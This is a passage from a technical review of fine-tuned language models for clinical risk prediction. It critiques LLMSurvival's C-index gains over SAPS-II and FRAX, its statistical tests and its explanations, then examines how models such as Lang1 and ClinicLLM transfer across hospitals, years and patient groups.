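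*T*ᵢ < *Y*ⱼ

and the correct answer is *i*. The C-index uses the same rule to decide which pairs to count, so the model trains on almost exactly the task that the C-index measures.

The alternative to comparing patients in pairs is to ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient will have a fracture within nine years. A patient last seen after eight years without a fracture would have to be left out, because her outcome in the ninth year is unknown. She can still be compared with someone who had a fracture after five years. However, the fracture training set has only about 600 people with a fracture, and every training pair has to include at least one of them.

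Even so, each cohort can yield millions of pairs, far more than the researchers needed. They therefore used a sample, matching patients who had the event with a limited number of patients who went longer without it. Adding more of these lower-risk patients improved the ranking at first, then stopped helping, and eventually made it worse.

The prompt describes both patients in words. Their order is random, because language models are sometimes biased towards whichever option comes first. When Wei and colleagues always put the reference patient first, the average C-index changed by less than 0.004. The language model keeps its original structure, with no added layer for predicting survival. Wei and colleagues call this an "unmodified" model, although fine-tuning changes its weights.

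### From 50 comparisons to a score

To score a new patient, LLMSurvival compares her with 50 "anchors", who are patients from the training set. Her score is the share of comparisons in which the model predicts that she will have the event first:

score = comparisons in which she is predicted to have the event first / 50

If the model predicts that the 72-year-old woman in intensive care will die before 38 of the 50 anchors, her score is 38 / 50, or 0.76. The score ranks her risk against the anchors and does not mean she has a 76% chance of dying. With randomly chosen anchors, a typical patient outranks about half of them, so the average score should be close to 0.50 in any cohort. The actual event rates were lower, as 22% of the intensive-care patients died and 7.5% of the bone-scan patients had a fracture.

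A harder set of anchors, such as 50 patients who all died, would lower all patients' scores but barely change their order. When Wei and colleagues tried such anchors, the C-index was almost the same as with random ones.

With 50 anchors, the score can take only 51 values, so some patients tie. Each patient also requires 50 runs of a model with seven or eight billion weights. Adding anchors improved the ranking at first but made little difference beyond a certain number.

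### What the models were given

The intensive-care cohort comes from *An empirical study of using radiology reports and images*, an earlier study by Lin, Wang and colleagues at the same laboratory. That study needed X-rays, so it included only the 9,928 patients who had a chest X-ray before their SAPS-II measurements were complete. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that doctors tend to order imaging for sicker patients. This probably helps to explain why deaths were so common in the cohort. LLMSurvival does not use the X-rays, but its results still apply only to patients who had one.

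The language model's inputs were the points that SAPS-II gives for patients' measurements, rather than the measurements themselves. They filled 15 columns, with the three chronic diseases combined into one column. In the simplest version of her case, the woman's description would include "age_score is 15", "uo_score is 11" (for urine output), "sysbp_score is 5" and "admissiontype_score is 6", with zeros for everything else. SAPS-II adds these numbers to get 37. The language model receives the same numbers and has to learn a better way to combine them. Its input would be the same whether she passed 450 mL of urine or 20 mL, because both get 11 points.

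For fractures, the model received ten inputs: age, sex, previous fracture, hip bone density in three categories, the number of diseases linked to osteoporosis, and whether the patient took each of five drugs. Neither task included clinical notes, so the study did not test the kind of input where a language model has the clearest advantage over a regression.

### The results

Both cohorts used 70% of patients for training, 10% for adjusting settings and 20% for the test. The researchers fine-tuned Llama and Qwen separately and trained several conventional models on the same inputs. Cox regression estimates each patient's rate of events as

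*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

where *h*₀ is a baseline rate that everyone shares, the *x*'s are the inputs and the *b*'s are the fitted weights. Cox-nnet and DeepSurv replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, and DeepHit uses a network to estimate the chance of an event in each of 20 periods. The table gives the overall C-indices with their 95% intervals.

| Model | Death in intensive care | Fracture |
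|---|---|---|
| Clinical score (SAPS-II or FRAX) | 0.746 (0.719–0.774) | 0.660 (0.614–0.701) |
| Cox regression | 0.753 (0.726–0.779) | 0.737 (0.694–0.782) |
| DeepHit | 0.730 (0.701–0.756) | 0.729 (0.681–0.773) |
| DeepSurv | 0.766 (0.739–0.791) | 0.730 (0.682–0.772) |
| Cox-nnet | 0.770 (0.744–0.796) | 0.684 (0.632–0.728) |
| LLMSurvival, Llama | 0.776 (0.752–0.800) | 0.742 (0.699–0.783) |
| LLMSurvival, Qwen | 0.784 (0.761–0.807) | 0.741 (0.699–0.784) |

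Llama outperformed SAPS-II by 0.030 and FRAX by 0.082. The two base models gave similar results on both tasks, which suggests that the method does not depend on one company's model.

### How much of the gain is refitting

For fractures, nearly all of Llama's gain over FRAX comes from refitting. Ordinary Cox regression on the same ten inputs had a C-index 0.077 higher than FRAX's, which is 94% of Llama's lead and only 0.005 short of it. In a revised version of the paper, Wei and colleagues also tested the same ranking method with logistic regression in place of the language model. Its C-index was 0.738, only 0.004 below Llama's.

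In intensive care, Cox regression improved on SAPS-II by only 0.007, while Cox-nnet, a small neural network, improved on it by 0.024. Cox-nnet's gain was 80% of Llama's (0.030) and 63% of Qwen's (0.038).

The cohort's own figures suggest why a flexible model did better than Cox regression here. Cox regression gives each column a single weight, so if more points mean a higher risk anywhere in a column, they have to mean a higher risk everywhere in it. SAPS-II's points no longer follow that pattern. These death rates are calculated from the published counts:

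| Finding | SAPS-II points | Patients | Died in the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No listed chronic disease | 0 | 8,682 | 20% |
| Metastatic cancer | 9 | 820 | 42% |
| Blood cancer | 10 | 341 | 46% |
| AIDS | 17 | 85 | 18% |
| Heart rate 70–119 | 0 | 3,406 | 21% |
| Heart rate 40–69 | 2 | 3,884 | 16% |

AIDS gets more points than either cancer, which was reasonable in 1991, before effective treatment for HIV. In this cohort, patients with AIDS died about as often as patients with none of the listed diseases. Only 85 patients had AIDS, and they may have differed in other ways, such as age. But a model that can learn a separate risk for 17 points will rank them better than one that must treat 17 as worse than 10.

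A regression with a separate weight for each step of the points table could learn this without a language model, and would probably close part of the gap. Wei and colleagues did not test one, nor did they test tree-based models, which handle such steps easily and often do well on tables. *SurvivalPFN* (Qi, Balazadeh and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in the same month, describes another possible competitor, a network pretrained on artificial censored data that makes predictions from a table of local patients without any fine-tuning.

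Llama's lead over the best neural network was 0.006 in intensive care and 0.012 for fractures. The abstract makes this advantage look larger by reporting average gains over all three networks, 2.1% in intensive care and 2.8% for fractures. Each average includes one network that performed poorly, DeepHit in intensive care and Cox-nnet for fractures.

The best argument for LLMSurvival is its consistency. Both versions were at or near the top on both tasks, while Cox-nnet was the strongest conventional model in intensive care and the weakest for fractures, which nobody could have known in advance. A hospital that had to choose one method without trying several might reasonably value that consistency. However, the neural networks used the same fixed settings in both cohorts, and Cox-nnet might have done better on fractures with settings chosen for that task.

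It is also unclear how much the language model's medical knowledge contributed. Fine-tuning it again with meaningless labels in place of the column names could test this. If the C-index stayed the same, the model would be acting as a large, expensive general-purpose network rather than drawing on medical knowledge.

### Patients who leave intensive care alive

Most intensive-care patients are discharged alive, and Wei and colleagues do not say how they handled these patients in their analysis. Their patient counts suggest that they treated them as censored at discharge. The test set has 1,984 patients, but the results for death within seven days cover only 1,239. The other 745 were probably discharged alive before the seventh day.

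Treating discharge as censoring changes which pairs the C-index counts. Suppose one patient goes home on day three and another dies on day six. A good model should give the second patient the higher risk, but the C-index excludes this pair because the first patient's follow-up ended before the second patient died. How the model ranks the two therefore doesn't affect its score. The same rule excludes such pairs from training.

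The C-index also counts pairs in which both patients died, so a model scores higher if it correctly predicts who died sooner. SAPS-II was designed to estimate whether a patient will die in hospital, not when.

The overall AUROC avoids both problems, because it compares every patient who died with every patient who did not. By this measure, SAPS-II scored 0.792, Llama 0.805 and Qwen 0.809:

| Measure | SAPS-II | Cox regression | Cox-nnet | Llama | Qwen |
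|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-index | 0.746 | 0.753 | 0.770 | 0.776 | 0.784 |
| Overall AUROC | 0.792 | 0.783 | 0.798 | 0.805 | 0.809 |

Llama leads SAPS-II by 0.013 and Qwen by 0.017, less than half their earlier leads. Refitted Cox regression does slightly worse than the original score. SAPS-II, a points score from 1993, therefore predicts the outcome it was designed for almost as well as a fine-tuned model with eight billion weights.

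A simple way to fix the C-index would be to treat everyone discharged alive as never dying in the unit, and to keep comparing them with all patients who die later. The models would need retraining on the extra pairs, and the results could favour either side.

For death within one day, Qwen had a C-index of 0.832 and SAPS-II had 0.771, but these results may not be real forecasts. The inputs include the worst values from the first 24 hours, and the paper does not make clear whether the one-day period started at admission. If it did, patients who died within a day died while staff were still collecting the inputs. This would affect every model in the comparison.

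### FRAX over two to five years

The paper describes FRAX's overall C-index of 0.660 as a result "at year 10", the horizon FRAX predicts, but very few patients had ten years of follow-up. Even the five-year results could include only the 322 of 2,235 people in the fracture test who had either had a fracture by then or been followed for the full five years.

Fractures were probably also far more common among those 322 people than among patients in a typical clinic. The whole test set probably contains about 170 people with a fracture, most of whom would have had it within five years, so up to half of the 322 may have had one.

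FRAX did relatively better over longer periods. Llama's AUROC was 0.114 higher than FRAX's at two years, 0.081 higher at three years and 0.061 higher at five. The five-year figures are imprecise, but one would expect this trend if FRAX, a ten-year tool, is at a disadvantage over two years.

Repeated codes for old fractures, which may have affected Qian and colleagues' study, could produce the same trend. Wei and colleagues counted any fracture recorded at least 15 days after the scan as new, and most repeated codes would appear early. In this cohort, 32% of people with a previous fracture had another one during follow-up, compared with 5% of the rest. Cox regression and the language model could learn this sixfold difference from the training data, but FRAX could not because its weights are fixed.

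The entry rules required at least two years of follow-up, so the researchers should know whether each person had a fracture in that time. Yet the two-year results cover only 1,738 of the 2,235 people in the cohort. The paper does not explain the difference, though perhaps the required two years could include visits before the scan.

The FRAX values came from the patients' records, so treatment could have prevented some of the fractures that FRAX predicted, as in Qian and colleagues' study. Because FRAX was at a disadvantage in several ways, the gap of 0.082 is not a good estimate of how much better a new model would be at the task FRAX was designed for.

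### Are the differences larger than chance?

An earlier version of the paper included a chart of C-indices that marked some differences between models with four stars, for p < 0.0001. The revised version omits the stars. Neither version names the test, but the chart showed the spread of C-indices across resampled sets of patients, and the laboratory's earlier study gives a good idea of how the differences may have been tested.

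Lin and colleagues drew 200 resamples and calculated each model's C-index in every one. They reported p = 0.01 for a comparison between a neural network (average C-index 0.7545) and Cox regression (0.7510), although the two 95% intervals overlap almost completely. An ordinary t-test gives nearly the same result if it treats the 200 C-indices for each model as 200 independent observations. The published intervals imply standard deviations of about 0.0155 and 0.0107, so

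*t* = 0.0035 / √((0.0155² + 0.0107²) / 200) = 2.6

and p is about 0.009. The same calculation comes close to the study's other published p-value, which is about one in a million.

This is the wrong test because dividing by 200 makes the p-value depend on the number of resamples. Drawing more resamples lowers it, even with no additional patients. Without that division, *t* is 0.19 and p is about 0.85.

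If Wei and colleagues used the same test with their 1,000 resamples, a difference of only 0.0025 between two models in intensive care would have received four stars. This is an inference from the earlier study, but it is still a reason to ignore the stars.

An interval for the difference itself would be better evidence. Wei and colleagues calculated one when they compared two ways of choosing anchors for Llama in intensive care, and it ran from −0.007 to 0.010. That comparison was between two versions of the same model, and the interval for Llama's lead over a different model, such as Cox-nnet, would probably be wider. A lead of 0.006 could therefore easily be due to chance, as could Llama's lead of 0.005 over Cox regression for fractures.

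Qwen's C-index leads over SAPS-II and FRAX are probably too large to be chance, but refitting and the way the study measured the outcomes affect these comparisons most. Its lead of 0.014 over Cox-nnet may be real but is harder to judge.

Lin and colleagues also found that adding X-rays and radiology reports to the SAPS-II inputs raised a neural network's C-index from 0.755 to 0.783, about the same as Qwen's 0.784 without them. The 0.783 may be too high, however, because the earlier study drew its resamples from all the patients before splitting them into training and test sets. A patient drawn twice could end up in both sets, and this would have happened to about half of the test patients. The similar scores therefore don't show that the language model made up for the missing images.

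### The written explanations

Wei and colleagues suggest that LLMSurvival's predictions can come with readable explanations. In their examples, they told the base models which patient would die first and asked for a reason. Because the explanation comes from a different version of the model that had already been given the answer, it does not show how the fine-tuned model reached its prediction.

Qwen's explanation in one of the examples is also wrong. The explanation was that patient B would die first because B had lower blood pressure and worse oxygen levels than patient A. But B had 6 points for oxygen and A had 9, so B's oxygen levels were better. B's blood pressure was lower only because A's was at least 200, and B had no points for blood pressure. Qwen seems to have treated the points as measurements, with fewer points meaning a lower reading.

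Llama's explanation cited B's extra points for type of admission. Neither explanation mentioned age, which had the largest gap in points. B had 18 points for being 80 or over, and A had 12. The paper describes the explanations as "grounded in known clinical risk factors", which is true of the factors they name but not of Qwen's description of these two patients.

### Turning the ranks into risks

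The study shows that a language model can be trained on censored patient data without changing the model's structure. This was the researchers' main aim, and they call the work a proof of concept. The models ranked patients at least about as well as good conventional models trained on the same inputs.

Unlike SAPS-II and FRAX, the model's scores do not yet give a doctor a probability, because the study did not convert the ranks into risks. The study therefore has no calibration results, and it had no external validation. Its charts show that intensive care patients with above-median scores died at 4.8 times the rate of the others, and that above-median patients in the other cohort had fractures at 4.0 times the rate of the rest. These ratios confirm that the ranking works, but they do not give any individual's risk.

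The conversion itself is not difficult. For death in intensive care, researchers could take patients who were not used for training and fit

logit(*p*) = *a* + *b* × score

to their outcomes. Suppose this gave *a* = −3.2 and *b* = 3.3. The woman with a score of 0.76 would then have a log-odds of −0.69, or a 33% risk of death, and a patient with a score of 0.50 would have a risk of 17.5%. The hospital would have to keep the same 50 anchors afterwards, because a different set could change the scores and make the formula wrong.

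Fractures need a method that allows for censoring. One option is a Cox regression with the score as its only input, which gives

risk by time *t* = 1 − *S*₀(*t*)^exp(*b* × score)

where *S*₀(*t*) is the chance that someone with a score of 0 has had no fracture by time *t*. If *S*₀ were 99% at two years and *b* were 3, a score of 0.76 would mean a two-year risk of 9.4%, and a score of 0.20 would mean 1.8%. This formula treats deaths as ordinary censoring, so it overstates the risk for the oldest and sickest. Correcting it would require dates of death, which the study did not use.

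In *Multimodal Survival Analysis with Locally Deployable Large Language Models*, Gögl, Watkinson and Yau train a language model to estimate cancer patients' survival probabilities directly, using clinical text, tables and genetic data. They describe the probabilities as calibrated. The model also writes a short prognosis, and a hospital can run it on its own machines.

Either approach needs enough patients with known outcomes at the chosen horizon. The intensive-care cohort has plenty, with roughly 220 deaths among the 10% of patients set aside for adjusting settings. FRAX estimates ten-year fracture risk, but very few patients in the New York cohort were followed for that long.

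## Whether gains hold with another model, hospital, year or patient group

Researchers often conclude that a prognostic model "generalises". They may mean that the method works with another base model, or that the trained model works at another hospital, in later years, or equally well for different groups of patients. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, because each needs its own test:

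| Claim | What the test changes | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The method works with another base model | The base model | The patients, the inputs and the effort spent on choosing settings |
| The trained model works at another hospital | The hospital | The model's weights, the prompt and any formula that turns its output into a risk |
| The trained model works in later years | The period, with all test patients treated after the last training patient | The weights, prompt, formula and hospital |
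| The trained model works equally well across patient groups | Nothing, but researchers report ranking and calibration for each group | The model, and the risk at which doctors act |

Some studies train a second model at a second hospital and present the result as evidence for the first. *The Foundational Capabilities of Large Language Models in Predicting Postoperative Risks* (2024) developed its methods on notes from one hospital, then repeated them on MIMIC-III, a dataset from a Boston hospital, to show that they were "generalizable". Language models again ranked patients better than the older methods, by as much as 0.30 in AUROC for death in hospital. This is useful to a hospital with thousands of recorded outcomes, which could train its own model in the same way. It does not test whether the first model would work on another hospital's patients, which a hospital with too few outcomes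 to train its own would need to know.

### Lang1

Jiang and colleagues examined all four claims for Lang1, their family of hospital language models. They built three versions from scratch at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The training text was half internet pages and half hospital notes on 11.7 million patients from 2003 to 2023. Training the 1-billion-weight version took about 30 days on 64 high-end processors and cost roughly $180,000.

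The researchers then fine-tuned the models on five tasks. Three were forecasts about a patient: readmission within 30 days of discharge, death in hospital, and length of stay, grouped into four bands. The other two were predicting whether an insurer would refuse to pay and scoring the chronic diseases a patient already had. The models received only the first 512 tokens (a few hundred words) of each note. For readmission, the models were trained on 362,259 notes from before June 2021, and the main test used 97,586 notes from 2024.

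Fine-tuned Lang1-1B, the billion-weight version, had AUROCs 0.036 to 0.068 higher than two fine-tuned general models, according to the paper. One was Llama 3.2, also with a billion weights. The other was a 70-billion-weight Llama that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the output of its own reasoning model. The lead over the smaller Llama depends heavily on whether the researchers trained a separate model for each task or one model for all five:

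| Task | Lang1-1B, separate | Llama 1B, separate | Lang1-1B, joint | Llama 1B, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Death in hospital | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Length of stay | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Chronic disease score | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Insurance denial | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

In a revised version from March 2026, Jiang and colleagues report average AUROCs of 0.852 for Lang1 and 0.724 for Llama, a lead of about 0.13 for Lang1. Llama's figure matches its result when trained on all tasks jointly, which lowered its average by about 0.10 but barely affected Lang1. When the models were trained separately for each task, Llama trailed by only 0.01 to 0.05. A hospital that is willing to train a model for each task should therefore expect Lang1 to lead by about 0.03.

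The general 70-billion-weight model averaged 0.805, but the researchers did not have enough memory to fine-tune it fully. They used LoRA instead, with corrections only 8 columns wide in two of the matrices in each layer. By a rough calculation, that left about 16 million weights to train, compared with a billion in each of the smaller models. The separately trained small Llama did better, averaging about 0.826, though it is one-seventieth the size. The limited fine-tuning therefore probably explains much of the large model's poor result, and the paper's title, *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, claims more than this comparison can support.

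Pretraining on hospital notes helped most when few notes were labelled with the patient's outcome. With 100 labelled notes, Lang1-1B's AUROC for readmission was 0.179 higher than that of a Llama model with extra training on biomedical text. With all 362,259 notes, even a network with no pretraining had an AUROC within 0.047 of Lang1's. The 7-billion-weight version of Lang1 was only marginally better than the 1-billion-weight one. NYUTron, a 109-million-weight model from the same hospitals in 2023, had a slightly lower average than Lang1.

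### Other base models

A method that works with only one base model may work because it happens to suit that model. LLMSurvival did about equally well with Llama and Qwen, and some other studies also report results with a second model.

Zhan and colleagues repeated their cancer study with Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many weights as their main model. Its zero-shot AUROC was only 0.014 higher. Their main finding was that adding examples of similar patients to the prompt made the smaller model predict death less often without improving its ranking of patients by risk. The larger model behaved the same way. It predicted death for 33.7% of patients without examples and 15.8% with them, close to the 16.4% who died, while its AUROC fell. Both models belong to the same family, so the comparison doesn't show whether the finding holds for other families.

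A gain from fine-tuning can look large simply because the base model was weak. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, turned MIMIC-III notes into 6,900 questions about what would happen later in a hospital stay, such as whether the patient would need dialysis. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b with LoRA and tested it on 500 of the questions:

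| Model | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, zero-shot | 0.699 | 0.199 |
| gpt-oss-120b, fine-tuned | 0.799 | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 0.795 | 0.146 |
| The same risk (24.8%) for every question | – | 0.200 |

Fine-tuning raised the model's AUROC by 0.10, but before fine-tuning its Brier score was no better than that of a constant guess. The fine-tuned model's AUROC was only 0.004 higher than GPT-5's. With about 124 "yes" answers in the test, each AUROC is uncertain by roughly 0.05 either way, so the difference is too small to tell the two models apart. These results don't show how much GPT-5 or a newer model would gain from the same training.

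Several studies have compared medical base models with general ones. Kasturi, Proctor and colleagues (2026), in *ICU mortality prediction using fine-tuned large language models on structured clinical data*, fine-tuned three models on data from 2,292 MIMIC-III patients. A general Llama model with 3 billion parameters predicted death with an AUROC of 0.990, better than a medical model with 8 billion.

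That figure is suspiciously high, since SAPS-II usually scores between 0.80 and 0.86. The inputs came partly from the Charlson index, a count of chronic diseases that researchers usually calculate from billing codes, and these codes can leak the outcome. If they did, the comparison shows which model made better use of the leaked information. The sample is also so small that a different random seed could change the models' ranking.

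*ChatCVD* (2025) made a larger comparison, of eight fine-tuned models on data from a US telephone survey. Three general models had the best AUROC, 0.84, while the four medical models scored between 0.77 and 0.82. But the task was to identify people who already had heart disease, not to predict outcomes. The researchers also used different LoRA settings for the medical and general models.

These results give no reason to prefer a model just because it was trained on medical text. Lang1 is the best evidence for specialised training, but its advantage comes from training on hospital notes rather than published medical literature. Those notes came from the hospitals where Jiang and colleagues tested it, so the advantage might be smaller elsewhere.

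### From New York to Boston

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Lang1-1B and the small Llama on NYU patients, then tested them on MIMIC-III patients from another hospital, in Boston. For comparison, they also fine-tuned both models on MIMIC-III. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Outcome | Base model | Trained and tested at NYU | Trained at NYU, tested on MIMIC-III | Trained and tested on MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
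| Readmission | Lang1-1B | 0.77 | 0.664 | 0.677 |
| Readmission | Llama 1B | 0.72 | 0.608 | 0.583 |
| Death in hospital | Lang1-1B | 0.96 | 0.837 | 0.855 |
| Death in hospital | Llama 1B | 0.95 | 0.831 | 0.773 |
| Length of stay | Lang1-1B | 0.77 | 0.652 | 0.648 |
| Length of stay | Llama 1B | 0.73 | 0.616 | 0.552 |

The Lang1 paper concludes that Lang1 transfers well, because the model from New York ranked Boston patients almost as well as one trained in Boston. For readmission the difference was 0.013. This could easily be chance, because the published margins of error, ±0.014, look like single standard errors, and a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) calls this kind of difference between a transferred and a local model the "transfer loss" and measures it with the C-index.

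Lang1's AUROC for readmission fell from 0.77 at NYU in New York to 0.664 in Boston, and its AUROC for death fell by about 0.12. NYU's published results therefore overstate how well the model would perform in Boston. The transfer loss instead compares the NYU-trained model with one trained in Boston, which shows whether Boston would have done better to train its own.

Most of the fall in performance is probably due to the patients and their notes, since the model trained in Boston did little better. MIMIC-III covers people who needed intensive care, whereas NYU's data include all kinds of inpatients, many of them obviously at low risk. With fewer of these easy cases, the MIMIC-III patients are harder to rank by risk.

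The transfer loss may also be small partly because the Boston model used for comparison was weak. For readmission, it was trained on 42,180 notes, about an eighth as many as the New York model. Llama trained in New York predicted all three outcomes in Boston better than Llama trained in Boston. When Jiang and colleagues cut the New York readmission data to the size of the Boston data, this advantage disappeared. They did not compare either model with a regression or tree-based model trained on the Boston hospital's tabular data, which might have done better than both.

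The results for death are much less certain. The Boston test had 566 notes, about 60 of them from patients who died, so the true value behind the 0.837 could plausibly be from 0.78 to 0.89.

*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) proposes a way to separate the causes of such a fall in performance. It separately tests the model on patients at the new hospital who resemble those in the training data. If the model does well on these patients but badly on the rest, the fall is mainly due to differences between the new hospital's patients and those in the training data. If it also does badly on the matched patients, the same findings probably lead to different outcomes at the two hospitals. In the paper's tests, prediction errors were larger for patients less like those in the training data, and matching sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a model could be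 used at another hospital.

Jiang and colleagues plotted calibration for all five tasks and describe Lang1 as well calibrated, but the plots cover NYU patients. In the training data, 10.9% of NYU patients were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 6% in MIMIC-III, which comes from a Boston hospital. The odds of readmission were therefore about 1.9 times as high at NYU. If nothing in the notes explained the difference, Boston patients with a predicted risk of 20% would have an actual risk of about 12%.

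Death rates differ in the other direction, at 1.9% in New York and 10.6% in Boston. The predictions should already reflect part of that difference, because notes about intensive-care patients describe sicker people, but measuring how much would require a calibration test in Boston.

### Words in place of local codes

One argument for language models is that they can make predictions easier to transfer to other settings. Hegselmann and colleagues replaced medical codes with written descriptions partly for this reason. In their preprint, the text embeddings did about as well as CLMBR-T-Base, Stanford's code-based model.

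*Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders* (Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues, 2026), published in its final version in July, includes a second test in UK Biobank, with 387,464 people and 20.4 million visits. The counts below show how many tasks each method clearly won when the regressions had very little training data. In the 8-patient setting, for example, they had eight patients with the outcome and eight without. The counts are taken from the October 2026 *Author Correction* because the July text gave the UK Biobank counts as Stanford's.

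| Patients per group | Stanford: text embeddings won | Stanford: CLMBR-T-Base won | UK Biobank: text embeddings won | UK Biobank: CLMBR-T-Base won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 64 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

On most tasks, no model was clearly best. CLMBR-T-Base was clearly best on a few tasks at Stanford, where its developers had trained it, and on none in Britain. This fits the idea that a code-based model predicts less well away from the site where it was trained, but the counts are too small to prove it. BioClinicalBERT, a much smaller language model trained on hospital notes, had an average AUROC of only 0.705, so not every text model does well.

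In the UK Biobank test, the researchers kept the language model unchanged but fitted a new regression to British patients' outcomes, so they did not test whether a finished prognostic model transfers. They showed that the embeddings contain useful information in both places. A hospital wanting to use the method would still need some patients with known outcomes, though perhaps only a few dozen.

In *Large language models improve transferability of electronic health record-based predictions across countries*, Kirchler, Ferro and colleagues (2026) came closer to a real transfer. Their method, GRASP, uses a language model to turn each medical code into an embedding, and a separate transformer makes the prediction. They trained it on UK Biobank to predict 21 diseases and death, and tested it on patients in Finland and at Mount Sinai in New York. The study has two important limits, according to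 the trade report *Semantic Models Improve EHR Risk Transfer*: the risks need recalibration in each new population, and all three countries are rich. Another trade report, *Predictive Analytics with Clinical LLMs*, describes a language model that was built from the structured records of 42,160 patients and gave consistent results at three outside institutions.

Predictors that don't use a language model can also work in other countries. *Cross-biobank generalizability and accuracy of electronic health record-based predictors* predicted the eight-year risk of 13 diseases from coded records in Finland, Estonia and Britain. Its models trained in Estonia and Britain also worked on patients from elsewhere, although the ones for breast, prostate and colorectal cancer did poorly everywhere. GRASP should therefore be judged by how much it adds to a carefully translated set of codes.

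Zero-shot models are not fitted to any hospital's data, so they avoid the problem of transferring trained weights from one hospital to another. Their predicted risks can still be wrong at any hospital. Survprompt, for example, failed calibration tests in both of its cancer cohorts.

### Later years

Hospitals train a model on past patients and use it on future ones, so its performance has to hold over time. Lang1's 2024 test is a fairly demanding check of this, since the model's readmission training labels end in May 2021. Jiang and colleagues found that its AUROC for readmission was lower for patients from late 2021 than for those from the training period, and lower again in 2024. NYUTron's AUROC also fell. The patient data had changed too, with 46% of patients staying two days or less in 2024, up from 42% in the training data.

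The 2024 test includes some patients whose earlier notes were in the training data, as would happen in real use. This could have raised the score if the model had memorised facts about them. When Jiang and colleagues removed these patients, the AUROC for readmission instead rose slightly, from 0.765 to 0.770. They suggest this is because returning patients were older (55 on average, compared with 42) and harder to predict.

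Pretraining on a newer and larger set of notes improved the 2024 results for the billion-parameter model but not for the smallest one. The new set had about 14 times as many words as the old one, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from newer notes or from more text.

In *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024) started with NYUTron's weights and fine-tuned a model, ClinicLLM, to predict readmission using admission notes from four hospitals in one system. Across all four hospitals, the AUROC fell from 0.769 for set-aside patients from the training period to 0.736 for new patients from the second half of 2021. The language model is now dated, but few studies since have reported results in such detail.

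The average hides how poorly the model did at the smallest hospital. For the later patients, its AUROC there was 0.512, hardly better than guessing, compared with 0.746 at the largest hospital. But ClinicLLM had scored 0.709 at the smallest hospital on patients from the training period, so it could rank that hospital's patients before July 2021. Something seems to have changed there afterwards, such as the way staff wrote notes or the kind of patient they admitted. The paper instead treats the gap as poor generalisation between hospitals.

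Chance may also have contributed to the fall. If the smallest hospital supplied the same share of the later patients as of the training notes, its test set had about 440 notes and 60 readmissions, and the AUROC would be uncertain by about 0.08 either way. That is not enough to explain a fall of 0.2, but the true AUROC could have been closer to 0.6 than to 0.5.

### Patient groups

Rahman and colleagues also reported ClinicLLM's results for groups of patients, again using the later test period:

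| Group | Training notes | Readmitted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 24,147 | 4.5% | 0.752 |
| 18 to 35 | 16,707 | 8.5% | 0.808 |
| 35 to 60 | 40,937 | 11.3% | 0.747 |
| Over 60 | 79,858 | 20.0% | 0.648 |
| Private insurance | 105,328 | 11.2% | 0.764 |
| Government insurance | 54,705 | 20.3% | 0.652 |
| Fewest chronic diseases | 110,258 | 9.4% | 0.748 |
| Most severe chronic diseases | 4,525 | 33.0% | 0.581 |

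ClinicLLM ranked patients over 60 much less well than it ranked younger adults. The older group supplied about half the training notes, so a shortage of data can't be the reason. Chronic diseases probably help the model pick out the few young adults who will return to hospital, but they are much less informative among older patients, most of whom have at least one. FRAX had similar difficulty with Swedish women aged 75 to 80.

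The gap between insurance groups may largely be an effect of age, because government insurance includes Medicare, which covers Americans aged 65 and over. Researchers would have to compare patients of the same age to find out whether insurance itself matters.

A group may have a low AUROC because its patients are harder for any model to rank, so a low score does not prove that the model is unfair to them. Rahman and colleagues could have tested this by fitting a simple regression and comparing the two models within each group. If both scored 0.65 among the over-60s, the limits of the notes would probably explain the low score, but if the regression scored 0.72 and the language model 0.65, the language model would be ranking those patients less accurately than it could.

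ClinicLLM improved on guessing less for the sickest patients than for the healthiest when predicting readmission. Its AUPRC was 1.3 times what guessing would achieve among the sickest and 2.6 times among the healthiest. The researchers suggest that it was comparatively good at finding readmissions among the sickest because its AUPRC was 0.43 there and 0.24 among the healthiest, but guessing would also score higher among the sickest.

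The differences between racial groups are harder to interpret. The AUROC was 0.727 for white patients and 0.717 for Black patients, a small gap. It was 0.578 for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, but only 704 training notes came from this group. If the group made up the same share of the test set, it would have about eight readmissions there, far too few to judge how well the model works for these patients.

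Lang1 shows a similar pattern with age. For readmission in 2024, Jiang and colleagues found the highest AUROC among patients aged 10 to 15 and the lowest among those aged 85 to 90. AUROC was also higher for women than for men, and for patients from Brooklyn than for those from Queens. In the revised preprint, they describe the variation as moderate and note that Lang1 did better than chance in every group, but that is a low standard for a model that might be used to decide who gets a follow-up visit.

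The results by patient group cover only readmission and only how well the model ranks patients by risk. The calibration plots combine all patients, so they could hide errors in particular groups. Suppose a hospital offers extra support to patients with a stated risk above 20%, and the model understates the risk for people over 85 by a third. A patient of 88 with a true risk of 27% would get a stated risk of 18% and no extra support, while a younger patient with the same true risk would get it. Researchers therefore need to plot calibration for each group, especially near the risk at which doctors act.

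### What local fine-tuning can repair

When a model does badly at a new hospital, the usual remedy is to fine-tune it on that hospital's patients. Rahman and colleagues tried this at each of their four hospitals. The table compares one model trained on all the hospitals with four trained locally, and includes the expected calibration error (ECE). All five were again tested on the later patients.

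| Hospital | Local training notes | AUROC, shared model | AUROC, local model | ECE, shared model | ECE, local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 0.746 | 0.740 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
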